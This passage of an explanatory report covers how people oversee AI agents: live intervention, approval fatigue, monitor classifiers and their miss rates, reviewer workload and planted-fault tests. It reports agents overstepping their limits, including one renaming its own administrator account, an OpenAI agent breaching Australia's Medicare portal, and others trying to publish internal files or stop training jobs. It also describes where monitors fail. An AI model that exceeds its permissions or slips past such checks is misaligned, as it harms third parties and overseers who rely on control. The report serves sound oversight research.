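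A planned experiment on security repairs could provide firmer evidence. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) define a "fake fix" as a change that passes the visible functional tests but leaves a security flaw. They expect more fake fixes when people use a language model, and plan to test this with 60 developers and a set of hidden security tests.

In their pilot with eight doctoral students, the difference was in the opposite direction. Two of the 16 submissions made without AI help were fake fixes, compared with none of the 16 made with it, but this could easily be due to chance. People were slightly faster with AI (13.8 minutes instead of 15.6). But they were writing repairs with an assistant, so even the full study won't directly measure how people judge a finished suggestion.

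None of these studies measured how often reviewers approve a bad repair to an agent. The results suggest that reviewers who know the work can use a suggestion critically, but that others may accept it without learning what went wrong. Reviewers could therefore apply the idea of a written provisional verdict to repairs by predicting what the agent would do with and without the change before they see the replay results. Nobody seems to have tested this with audit reports.

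## Intervening while the agent is still running

When a reviewer opens a report on a finished run, every irreversible action in it has already taken effect. A repair can improve the next run, but it can't recall an e-mail the agent has already sent. Restoring the agent doesn't undo such effects either, and it often leaves the original mistake in place. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

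To prevent an action, a reviewer needs

time until a warning arrives + time to understand it + time to stop the agent < time until the action

In the renamed-account run, the agent acted about once every 13 seconds. It would have taken about 46 more actions while a reviewer spent ten minutes reading a report. Either the agent has to wait while the reviewer reads, or the report has to be very short.

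### Where a person can step in

| Point | What the reviewer sees | How long they have |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | the task, the permissions and perhaps a plan | as long as they like |
| Approval request | one proposed action | as long as they like, while the agent waits |
| Alert | a warning, ideally with the passage behind it | until the next harmful action, perhaps seconds |
| Pause | the run so far and the current state of files and accounts | until the delay itself does harm |
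| Takeover | the same, plus the controls | until the task's own deadline, minus the time to catch up |
| After the end | the whole trace and the audit report | as long as they like, but too late for irreversible actions |

Developers already intervene at several of these points. In interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it live, and reviewing the result. The first two don't require anyone to act faster than the agent. For example, the read-only login suggested for the renamed-account run would work without anyone watching. But limits set in advance only cover dangers that somebody foresaw, and they can't block actions the job requires, such as sending messages when the agent's job is to answer customers.

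Conditions can keep changing while an agent is paused. If the agent has moved half of a firm's customer records to a new system, stopping there may be worse than finishing. A reviewer who takes over also needs to know the current state of the work. Bainbridge described this difficulty in plant operators who had to act on very little information. Pausing the agent before taking over gives the reviewer time to catch up.

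### Automated warnings

Nobody can watch a run of several hours closely, so a reviewer who wants to intervene during the run depends on an automated monitor. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends systems that track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anything unusual, and either halt the agent or call a person.

In this account, how much monitoring an agent needs depends on three things. The first is the stakes, such as access to financial data or effects on someone's health. The second is whether its actions are reversible, which payments, deletions and sent messages are not. The third is what the agent's design allows it to do, such as picking its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. An agent that summarises documents in a test environment needs much less monitoring than one that can move money.

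Partnership on AI wants checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure. In the renamed-account run, for example, a check on individual actions could have caught the rename but would probably have missed the 81 waiting turns. One waiting turn is harmless, so a monitor has to count them to detect the problem.

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people with warnings or miss critical failures.

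A warning also helps only if the response to it works. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. In the Hugging Face case, staff received an alert but let the run continue. A monitor that halts the agent before staff decide whether it should continue would avoid that kind of misjudgement, but every false alarm would then interrupt the work.

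### How often people step in now

*Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), found that 68% of deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues received 306 responses between July and October 2025 and kept the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Teams largely chose short runs on purpose, giving up some capability to keep control, so an intervention in this survey doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong.

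An agent can run unattended for a while even if it takes only ten steps. Two thirds of the systems were allowed minutes or longer to respond, and some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also improved a great deal since the study, so the typical run may now be longer.

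People still intervene regularly in newer systems. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of software development for banking products, people intervened an average of 2.9 times per request (median 2). These interventions included clarifying the request, steering the work, and correcting mistakes.

The largest set of usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of each turn, which is the time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

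Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in.

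That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't show that users catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some interrupted because they already had what they needed. An experienced user may just be quicker to notice that the agent is wasting time.

On Anthropic's wider service for software developers, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones, where more could go wrong. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for help itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent can only ask about doubts it has, and the agent that renamed its account never asked whether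 it should.

A Claude model classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check its classifications. The data also cover only one company's models.

### Asking often or being read carefully

Each approval request gives the reviewer a chance to stop a harmful action, but it also takes some of the attention needed for the next request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

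The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99% of the requested actions are harmless, a careful user should approve about 99% of them. Users can also reject a plan over taste or priorities, so a rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

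Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue from repeated requests would produce such a drop, but it can't explain the low starting rate. Even if a firm asked so rarely that its reviewers stayed as alert as these testers were early on, they would still miss about five out of six dangerous commands. The reviewers would also need a clearer account of what each command would do.

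People added very little to the classifier in this experiment. They stopped only six commands that it allowed, and both allowed another 110. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product easier to use. The programmer Simon Willison is convinced by the experiment that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through (Willison, 2026). He is more worried about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely solved that problem. He prefers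 to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests, either altogether or for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A firm that requires approval too often may therefore end up with no approval step at all.

### Asking only when it matters

Asking only before irreversible actions can reduce the number of approval requests. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests instead of 1,000. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would finish in about a quarter of an hour.

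This depends on labelling actions correctly. Again, a model made the estimate, and it may have used a narrower meaning of "irreversible" than the one given earlier. A rule based on the everyday meaning might allow the account rename. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, like the two customer credits that exceeded a company's cap.

Another way is to let a monitor judge each action and call a person only when it keeps finding problems, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend it to most of its other apps.

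Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and make edits within the current project without a check. A fast classifier checks every other action and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning. If the second check also flags the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the system turns to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

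The second check greatly reduces false alarms. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, the fast classifier alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full procedure blocked 0.4%. But the full procedure also missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

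False alarms add up in long runs. If 0.4% of harmless actions were wrongly refused, 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 refusals on average, enough to call in a person. A limit on refusals that suits a one-hour session may therefore be too low for an overnight run.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. This stops the agent from persuading it to approve an action, and keeps out hostile text from web pages. The restriction also hides some useful evidence. In the renamed-account run, such a classifier could have checked the edit to the user directory against the task, which didn't call for one. It might not have noticed that the agent then wrote to the wrong colleague, because Mike Chen's name was in the conversation header that the browser returned.

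Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode prevented inside the company. One agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. Another was about to shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and a third was about to grant far broader access than someone had requested. In each case, the agent then found a safer approach or asked the user. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

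### How long the Medicare breach went unnoticed

Without a working alert, a harmful action can go undiscovered long after the run ends. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the Australian government later released to reconstruct what happened next.

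| Australian date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | agent gains access | 0 |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | agency staff read the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 24 September | news of the breach becomes public in Australia | 97 |

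The access took place on 18 June in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) counts from that date to the Australian date of the e-mail, which adds a day.

OpenAI began searching its earlier training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident in July, and found the Medicare access in mid-August, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). No alert had revealed the breach, though the evidence had presumably been in OpenAI's records since June. Nobody might have looked for it without the Hugging Face incident. The same search found activity affecting three other Australian health and crime statistics services.

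Government systems didn't detect the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

Better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, but not the next 29, when OpenAI knew but had not told the agency. OpenAI then wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled the response better.

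The first account of the damage was also incomplete. In its e-mail, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. According to IT-Online, OpenAI later said that the agent had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. The agent also wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed individual patients' records. Anyone relying on the e-mail to decide how urgently to respond would have underestimated the problem, and the agency did initially rate the impact as low.

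### What a report during the run would need to contain

A reviewer who has to decide about an action in the next few minutes can't use a full audit report. Nothing has failed yet, so there is no decisive step to find. The reviewer needs a partial report that covers:

- the action the agent is about to take, and whom or what it would affect;
- whether anyone could undo it, how, and until when;
- which part of the user's instructions permits it, if any;
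- what the agent has already changed outside its own workspace;
- important facts that nobody has checked, with links to the evidence;
- what would happen if the agent waited, and a safer alternative if there is one.

For the renamed account, such a report could be short: "The agent is about to rename its own administrator account to 'Alex Turner'. The task requires no account changes. The agent has not yet contacted Alex Turner. An administrator can reverse the rename by hand." That takes about eight seconds to read. Most of it would come from the instruction and the record of earlier actions, but a monitor would still have to recognise the rename as worth reporting.

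The permission item needs particular care because misjudged consent was the main reason for the auto-mode misses that Anthropic examined. Quoting the user's words would let the reviewer judge whether "clean up old branches" covers deleting shared copies of the code.

The closest existing system is AgentGUI, an interface that Zhao and colleagues tested for looking up information. The user can watch the agent's actions live and interrupt at any time with a new instruction. But the automated manager writes an audit report only when the user asks for one or when the agent stops before finishing the task. The report would come too late to stop an e-mail that the agent had already sent.

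These audits can help an agent finish its work. Zhao and colleagues asked agents running on small models to produce 15 files from a simulated patient's records. After one audit, the share of tasks completed rose from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for a larger one. The scoring program only checked whether the files existed. No comparison group got a second attempt without an audit, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attempt.

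ReplayRCA's live track comes closer on timing because it stops the run before every irreversible action. But its supervisor is a model, and no person receives a report. Auto mode can hand a decision to a person, but as Anthropic describes it, this means returning to ordinary approval requests, without an account of the run so far. None of the three gives a reviewer a partial audit report before an irreversible action. Zhao and colleagues list experiments with live human steering as future work.

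## Estimating the reviewer time needed

Somebody has to read every audit report and answer every alert. A firm can estimate how many reviewers this will take before it deploys its agents, and it often finds that it can't afford to have a person check every run.

### The workload calculation

The number of reviewers depends on four quantities:

reviewers = runs per day × share flagged × minutes per review / (60 × usable hours per reviewer)

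The share flagged depends in turn on the monitor and on how common faults are:

share flagged = fault rate × share of faulty runs flagged + (1 − fault rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a firm has 500 runs a day, of which 2% are faulty, and its monitor flags 90% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones. The monitor will flag 9 of the 10 faulty runs and about 25 of the 490 sound ones, or about 34 in all. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the flagged runs will take about 11 hours a day, compared with 167 hours for all 500.

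With five usable hours per reviewer, the firm needs 2.2 reviewers a day, so it has to employ three. Many firms will instead give this work to existing staff. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. The 56 hours of review in a five-day week would use up all the reviewing time of about six to nine such developers.

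The firm also needs spare capacity. Even if faults and false alarms occur independently, about one day in twenty will have 43 or more flagged runs, which require over 14 hours of reading. Real peaks are probably higher, because a change to a model or an instruction can cause faults in many runs at once.

### When faults become ten times rarer

Better agents reduce this workload less than one might expect:

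| | 2% of runs faulty | 0.2% of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged per day | 9 | 0.9 |
| Sound runs flagged per day | 24.5 | 25 |
| Review time per day | 11.2 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Chance that a flagged run is faulty | 27% | 3.5% |
| Review time per faulty run flagged | 1.2 hours | 9.6 hours |

Ninety per cent of the faults are gone, but the firm saves only a quarter of the review time because most warnings were already about sound runs. Reviewers now see about 28 false alarms for every real fault, which makes it harder to stay attentive.

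Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% helps much more. It cuts review time from 11.2 to 4.6 hours a day when 2% of runs are faulty, and from 8.6 to 2 hours when 0.2% are.

### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

A firm can also use the agent's own confidence to decide which results a person checks. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach with 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated how confident it was in its answer. Answers above a confidence threshold would go through automatically, and a person would review the rest. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

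Without review, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. A firm with 500 such runs a day and 20-minute reviews would need 16 more hours of reviewer time a day with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, its confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing.

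These figures include a safety margin, so they are higher than the minimum review needed. Sonnet 5's arrangement reached an estimated 85.6%, well above the target, and a version with only 12% review would also have met the target on the test cases. A similar version for GPT-5.4, with 12.5% review, would have missed it, so Sonnet 5's advantage doesn't depend on the margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, and the method found no suitable threshold that avoided sending every case to a person.

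### If reviewers are less accurate than assumed

No person reviewed any cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received correctly, and calculated

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer accuracy

For Sonnet 5, this gives 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856.

The gain from each review is the reviewer's accuracy minus the agent's accuracy on the same case. Suppose the agent is right in 60% of the cases it is unsure about. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time raises accuracy on those cases by 30 percentage points, while one who is right 80% of the time raises it by 20, so the firm needs 50% more reviews with the less accurate reviewer to get the same gain. It may need even more, because the extra reviews will include cases where the agent was already more likely to be right.

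Chatrath and colleagues repeated their calculations with reviewers who are right 80% of the time:

| Share of cases reviewed | Reviewers 90% accurate | Reviewers 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, 76% target | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4, 76% target | 39.2% | 68.8% |
| Average over 16 systems and 31 targets | 53.0% | 76.3% |

With the less accurate reviewers, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a person. No arrangement that let the agent handle some cases alone could meet a target above 77.5%.

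A firm may set its threshold before it discovers that its reviewers are less accurate than it assumed. Sonnet 5's original arrangement would still have met the 76% target with reviewers who were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's needed reviewers who were right at least 80.5% of the time.

The 90% assumption may well be optimistic. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people judged only about three quarters of an agent's answers correctly, even though they didn't have to supply the right answer. Clinicians might do better in their own field, but they would mostly see the cases that the agent found difficult, which a fixed accuracy for all reviewed cases doesn't reflect.

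### What happened when code outpaced reviewers

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their reviewers can keep up with. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally checks before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

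By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
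| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the percentages fell. Because the total had tripled, the number with a person's comment rose by roughly two thirds, about in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the additional code got a quick approval or no human review.

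AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, and He and colleagues had no record of how long people spent reading. But reviewers had more to read per pull request, since the median size rose from 35 to 61 changed lines.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and AI-authored changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss code that will be hard to maintain and defects that no one has found yet. The company was also unusually committed to AI and did not limit spending on its coding tools, so other firms may see smaller increases.

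Much of the work in public software projects also goes unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' open repositories, which had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. For "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

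Agents' work doesn't always take longer to get through review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents may have had smaller and better-defined tasks. The comparison by He and colleagues partly removes this difference by adjusting for size.

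### Ways to protect reviewers' attention

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways for employers to avoid overloading reviewers. Enforced breaks limit how long a person reviews without rest, and shifts spread the oversight of a long or high-stakes run over several people. Role separation means nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. Employers should also drop targets that discourage careful reading. For example, a company studied by He and colleagues used a target to reward merged pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to approve them quickly.

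Most of these measures require more staff. In the example of 500 runs, if breaks and practice without AI reduce each reviewer's usable time from five hours a day to three and a half, the firm needs four reviewers instead of three. Role separation can also make each review longer, because a reviewer who didn't start the run has to find out what it was for. If this adds ten minutes per review, the daily workload rises from 11 hours to nearly 17.

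Two other suggestions, batch review and automated checks, could save time. In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together, so the reviewer doesn't have to get back into the subject for each one. Automated checks can handle anything that doesn't need human judgement.

There is little direct evidence for these measures. Mitchell and colleagues tested none of them and call for new experiments. There seems to be no published trial of shifts or role separation with people who review AI agents. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, so limiting session length is sensible, but the experiment didn't test whether breaks restore attention. Automated checks are widely used, but He and colleagues' data don't show whether the checks helped human reviewers catch more.

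Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey favoured organisational support and resources for review, and passing more work back to code authors. For example, authors might have to improve their code with an AI reviewer before a colleague sees it. The ratings came from developers who had used such strategies, and they don't show how much time the strategies saved.

Employers can at least look for signs of overload. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether review times fail to rise when the work becomes more complex. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know about the measure could leave reports open longer.

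### When review costs as much as the work

If a person could do a task in 20 minutes, a firm that spends 20 minutes reviewing each run saves no labour by using an agent. It has to review fewer runs or review them faster, or the agent isn't worth having. A purely financial test for whether to review a run is

cost of review < chance of a fault × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided

Suppose a review costs $30 and reviewers catch half the faults in the runs they review. In the original example, reviewing a flagged run is worthwhile if catching a fault avoids a loss of more than about $220. For an unflagged run, the threshold is about $28,000, because only one in 466 is faulty. A firm that considers only its own costs will therefore leave most unflagged runs unread. If faults become ten times rarer as agents improve, the threshold for flagged runs rises to about $1,700, so the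 firm will have less reason to read those too.

This may be a reasonable way to use scarce time if the firm bears the losses itself. But the harm can fall on others, as it did in the Medicare breach. Without legal duties or liability, a firm has little financial reason to count their losses.

Some companies have already decided against human review. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." However, OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which develops an operating system, require human review of every pull request.

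The financial argument against review is weaker for long runs. If an agent does work that would take a skilled person 16 hours, an hour of review is only about 6% of that time. But an hour is enough only if the audit report condenses the run well. Monitors also miss more in long traces than in short ones.

### Handing the review to another model

A second model can review an agent's work within seconds or minutes, without fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did. Even an imperfect model is likely to catch some problems in runs that nobody would otherwise read.

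Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic review each other's answers to 20 questions about a real software project. Reviews took a median of 25 seconds in one direction and about two minutes in the other. Claude Opus 5 judged that the reviewer made a point that would have substantially improved the answer in 8 of the 20 cases (40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%). In every case, either the review or the answer came from Claude Opus 5's own model family. Xu and Chen didn't measure whether the reviews led to better software.

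The main worry about delegation is that two models may make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 10%, 1% of faults would get past both models if their misses were independent, and 5.5% would if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. False alarms follow the same formula.

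The effect on reviewers also depends on how the firm combines the two monitors' warnings. The table shows this for the 500 runs a day, assuming the second monitor is as accurate as the first. One monitor alone passes on 9 faulty runs and creates 11.2 hours of work.

| A person reviews the run if | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| either monitor flags it | 9.9 faulty runs, 19.2 hours | 9.5 faulty runs, 15.2 hours |
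| both monitors flag it | 8.1 faulty runs, 3.1 hours | 8.6 faulty runs, 7.1 hours |

Independent monitors are more useful under both rules, because they catch more faults under one and remove more false alarms under the other. But a second monitor can't do both at once. A firm that wants to miss fewer faults has to give its reviewers more to read, unless it also lets a model decide which warnings to dismiss.

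It isn't clear how strongly models' errors are correlated in practice. Xu and Chen cite one study in which a different model and a fresh copy of the same model found partly different planted errors, and another in which answers sometimes got worse after a different model reviewed them. Using another company's model may reduce shared mistakes, but a firm would have to measure the overlap on its own faults to know by how much.

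A model's review can also fail without anyone noticing. Xu and Chen found that an earlier version of their software had accepted a favourable verdict as a completed review even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the material. They later found that it had also accepted verdicts from reviewers whose program had ended with an error. The software had not recorded which reviews this affected, so they had to exclude 25 observations from their main study and start collecting again. A firm that delegates review to a model therefore needs a record of what the reviewing model received and whether it finished.

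Delegation may not save reviewers much time either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. Perhaps those with the heaviest workloads were the most likely to use it, which could hide a benefit. But people still have to read an AI reviewer's comments and decide which ones are right.

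## Testing whether the review catches errors

A firm can have enough reviewers with enough time and still not know whether they would notice a fault. Its ordinary records won't show this, because a careful approval and a careless one look the same in a log. To find out, the firm has to give its reviewers runs with known faults and count how many they reject.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it isn't enough alone |
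|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | faulty runs rejected / faulty runs reviewed | someone who rejects everything scores 100% |
| False alarm rate | sound runs rejected / sound runs reviewed | someone who accepts everything scores 0% |
| Confidence when wrong | average confidence in wrong decisions | it is also low for someone who doubts everything |
| Time to decision | minutes from opening the report to the verdict | a quick reviewer may be careless or skilled |
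| Useful interventions | interventions that improved the result / all interventions | someone who hardly ever intervenes can score well |

A rejection should count as catching an error only if the reviewer names the actual fault. A reviewer who rejects the renamed-account run because no server started has reached the right verdict but may not have noticed the rename.

The share of useful interventions is the hardest to calculate, because the firm needs to know what would have happened without them. To find out, it can restart a sample of runs from a saved state, with and without the reviewer's correction, as the ReplayRCA benchmark does for repairs.

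### Why activity proves little

Hours logged, reports opened and approvals given show only that somebody took part. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but still handed in faulty code in 37 of those 65. They fixed more defects in the second half of the session without checking more often, so a manager who counted checks would have missed the improvement.

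Sensors did not help much either. Participants wore a watch that measured their heart and breathing, but none of its readings reliably distinguished fixed defects from missed ones. They also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze. Overall, people looked at fewer points per minute when they dealt with the defect (147) than when they did not (167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another looked at more points per minute when they fixed the defect.

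Approvals have a further problem if developers also use them to train agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve quickly, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approval rates could rise while oversight gets worse. They don't report a case where this has happened.

One suggestion is to watch for reviewers who disagree with the agent less over time, or who stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. These are useful warning signs, but less disagreement can also mean the agent has improved. Reviewers can also inflate a count of evidence requests by opening every link without reading anything.

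### How to plant an error

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and regard missed ones as direct evidence of weakened judgement. Airport security uses the same idea under the name threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray picture of a real bag, and then tells the screener that it was a test. For agent runs, a test could go as follows:

1. *Choose realistic faults.* Faults that reviewers missed in the past are a good source. A second person should confirm that each fault is detectable from the material the reviewer will receive. The set should range from easy to hard, because a firm can get almost any catch rate by choosing its faults.
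2. *Hide them among normal runs.* A planted run should arrive through the usual queue in the usual format. If someone changes one step, the later steps have to match, or the contradiction will give the test away. Another reviewer can receive the unchanged run, which measures false alarms on the same material.
3. *Prevent real harm.* The firm should use copies or simulated services, so that nothing takes effect when a reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the software changed only the text on the screen. A few people should keep a list of the planted runs and remove them afterwards, so that nobody acts on one by mistake.
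4. *Score the decision.* The firm records the verdict, the fault the reviewer named, their confidence and the time they took, all before revealing the test.
5. *Give feedback.* The reviewer sees the fault and the evidence for it soon afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

If the firm plants the fault in the trace and lets the monitor write the report as usual, it tests the monitor and the reviewer together. When nobody catches the fault, the firm has to check whether the report mentioned it. To test the reviewer's reading alone, the firm can plant the fault in the report, for example by adding a false finding or ticking off a requirement that the agent did not meet.

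### What a good score proves

If a reviewer catches each planted fault with probability *p*, the chance of catching all *n* of them is *p*ⁿ. A perfect score makes low values of *p* implausible. At 95% confidence, it supports a catch rate of at least

0.05^(1/*n*)

The table also includes results with one miss, which need a slightly longer calculation.

| Planted faults caught | Catch rate supported at 95% confidence |
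|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 20 of 20 | at least 86% |
| 19 of 20 | at least 78% |
| 60 of 60 | at least 95% |
| 59 of 60 | at least 92% |
| 299 of 299 | at least 99% |

A reviewer who misses about one fault in seven would still catch 20 out of 20 in 5% of such tests, so a perfect score doesn't show that the reviewer catches nearly every fault. The calculation assumes that catching one fault doesn't affect the chance of catching the next, and it doesn't cover kinds of fault that the firm didn't plant.

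In the earlier example of a firm with 500 runs a day, one planted run a day would add 20 minutes to about 11 hours of review. The team would review 20 planted faults in four working weeks and 60 in twelve. Testing each of three reviewers separately on the same number of faults would take three times as long. Pooling their results is quicker but can hide a weak reviewer. If four people catch every fault and a fifth catches half, the team as a whole catches 90%.

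A firm can also have a second person recheck finished reviews, which tests reviewers on real faults. About 27% of the flagged runs in the example are faulty, so 75 of them would contain about 20 real faults and take 25 hours to recheck. Rechecking wouldn't work for the unflagged runs, because only one in 466 is faulty and finding 20 faults would mean rechecking over 9,000 runs. The second person may also overlook the same faults as the first.

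### How testing affects the reviewers

Planting faults makes reviewers encounter them more often. In the example, one extra faulty run a day makes little difference when 27% of flagged runs are already faulty. If better agents bring that share down to 3.5%, the same planted run roughly doubles it, to 7%. The planted faults give reviewers more practice and probably help them stay alert, so the catch rate the firm measures may hold only as long as it keeps planting faults.

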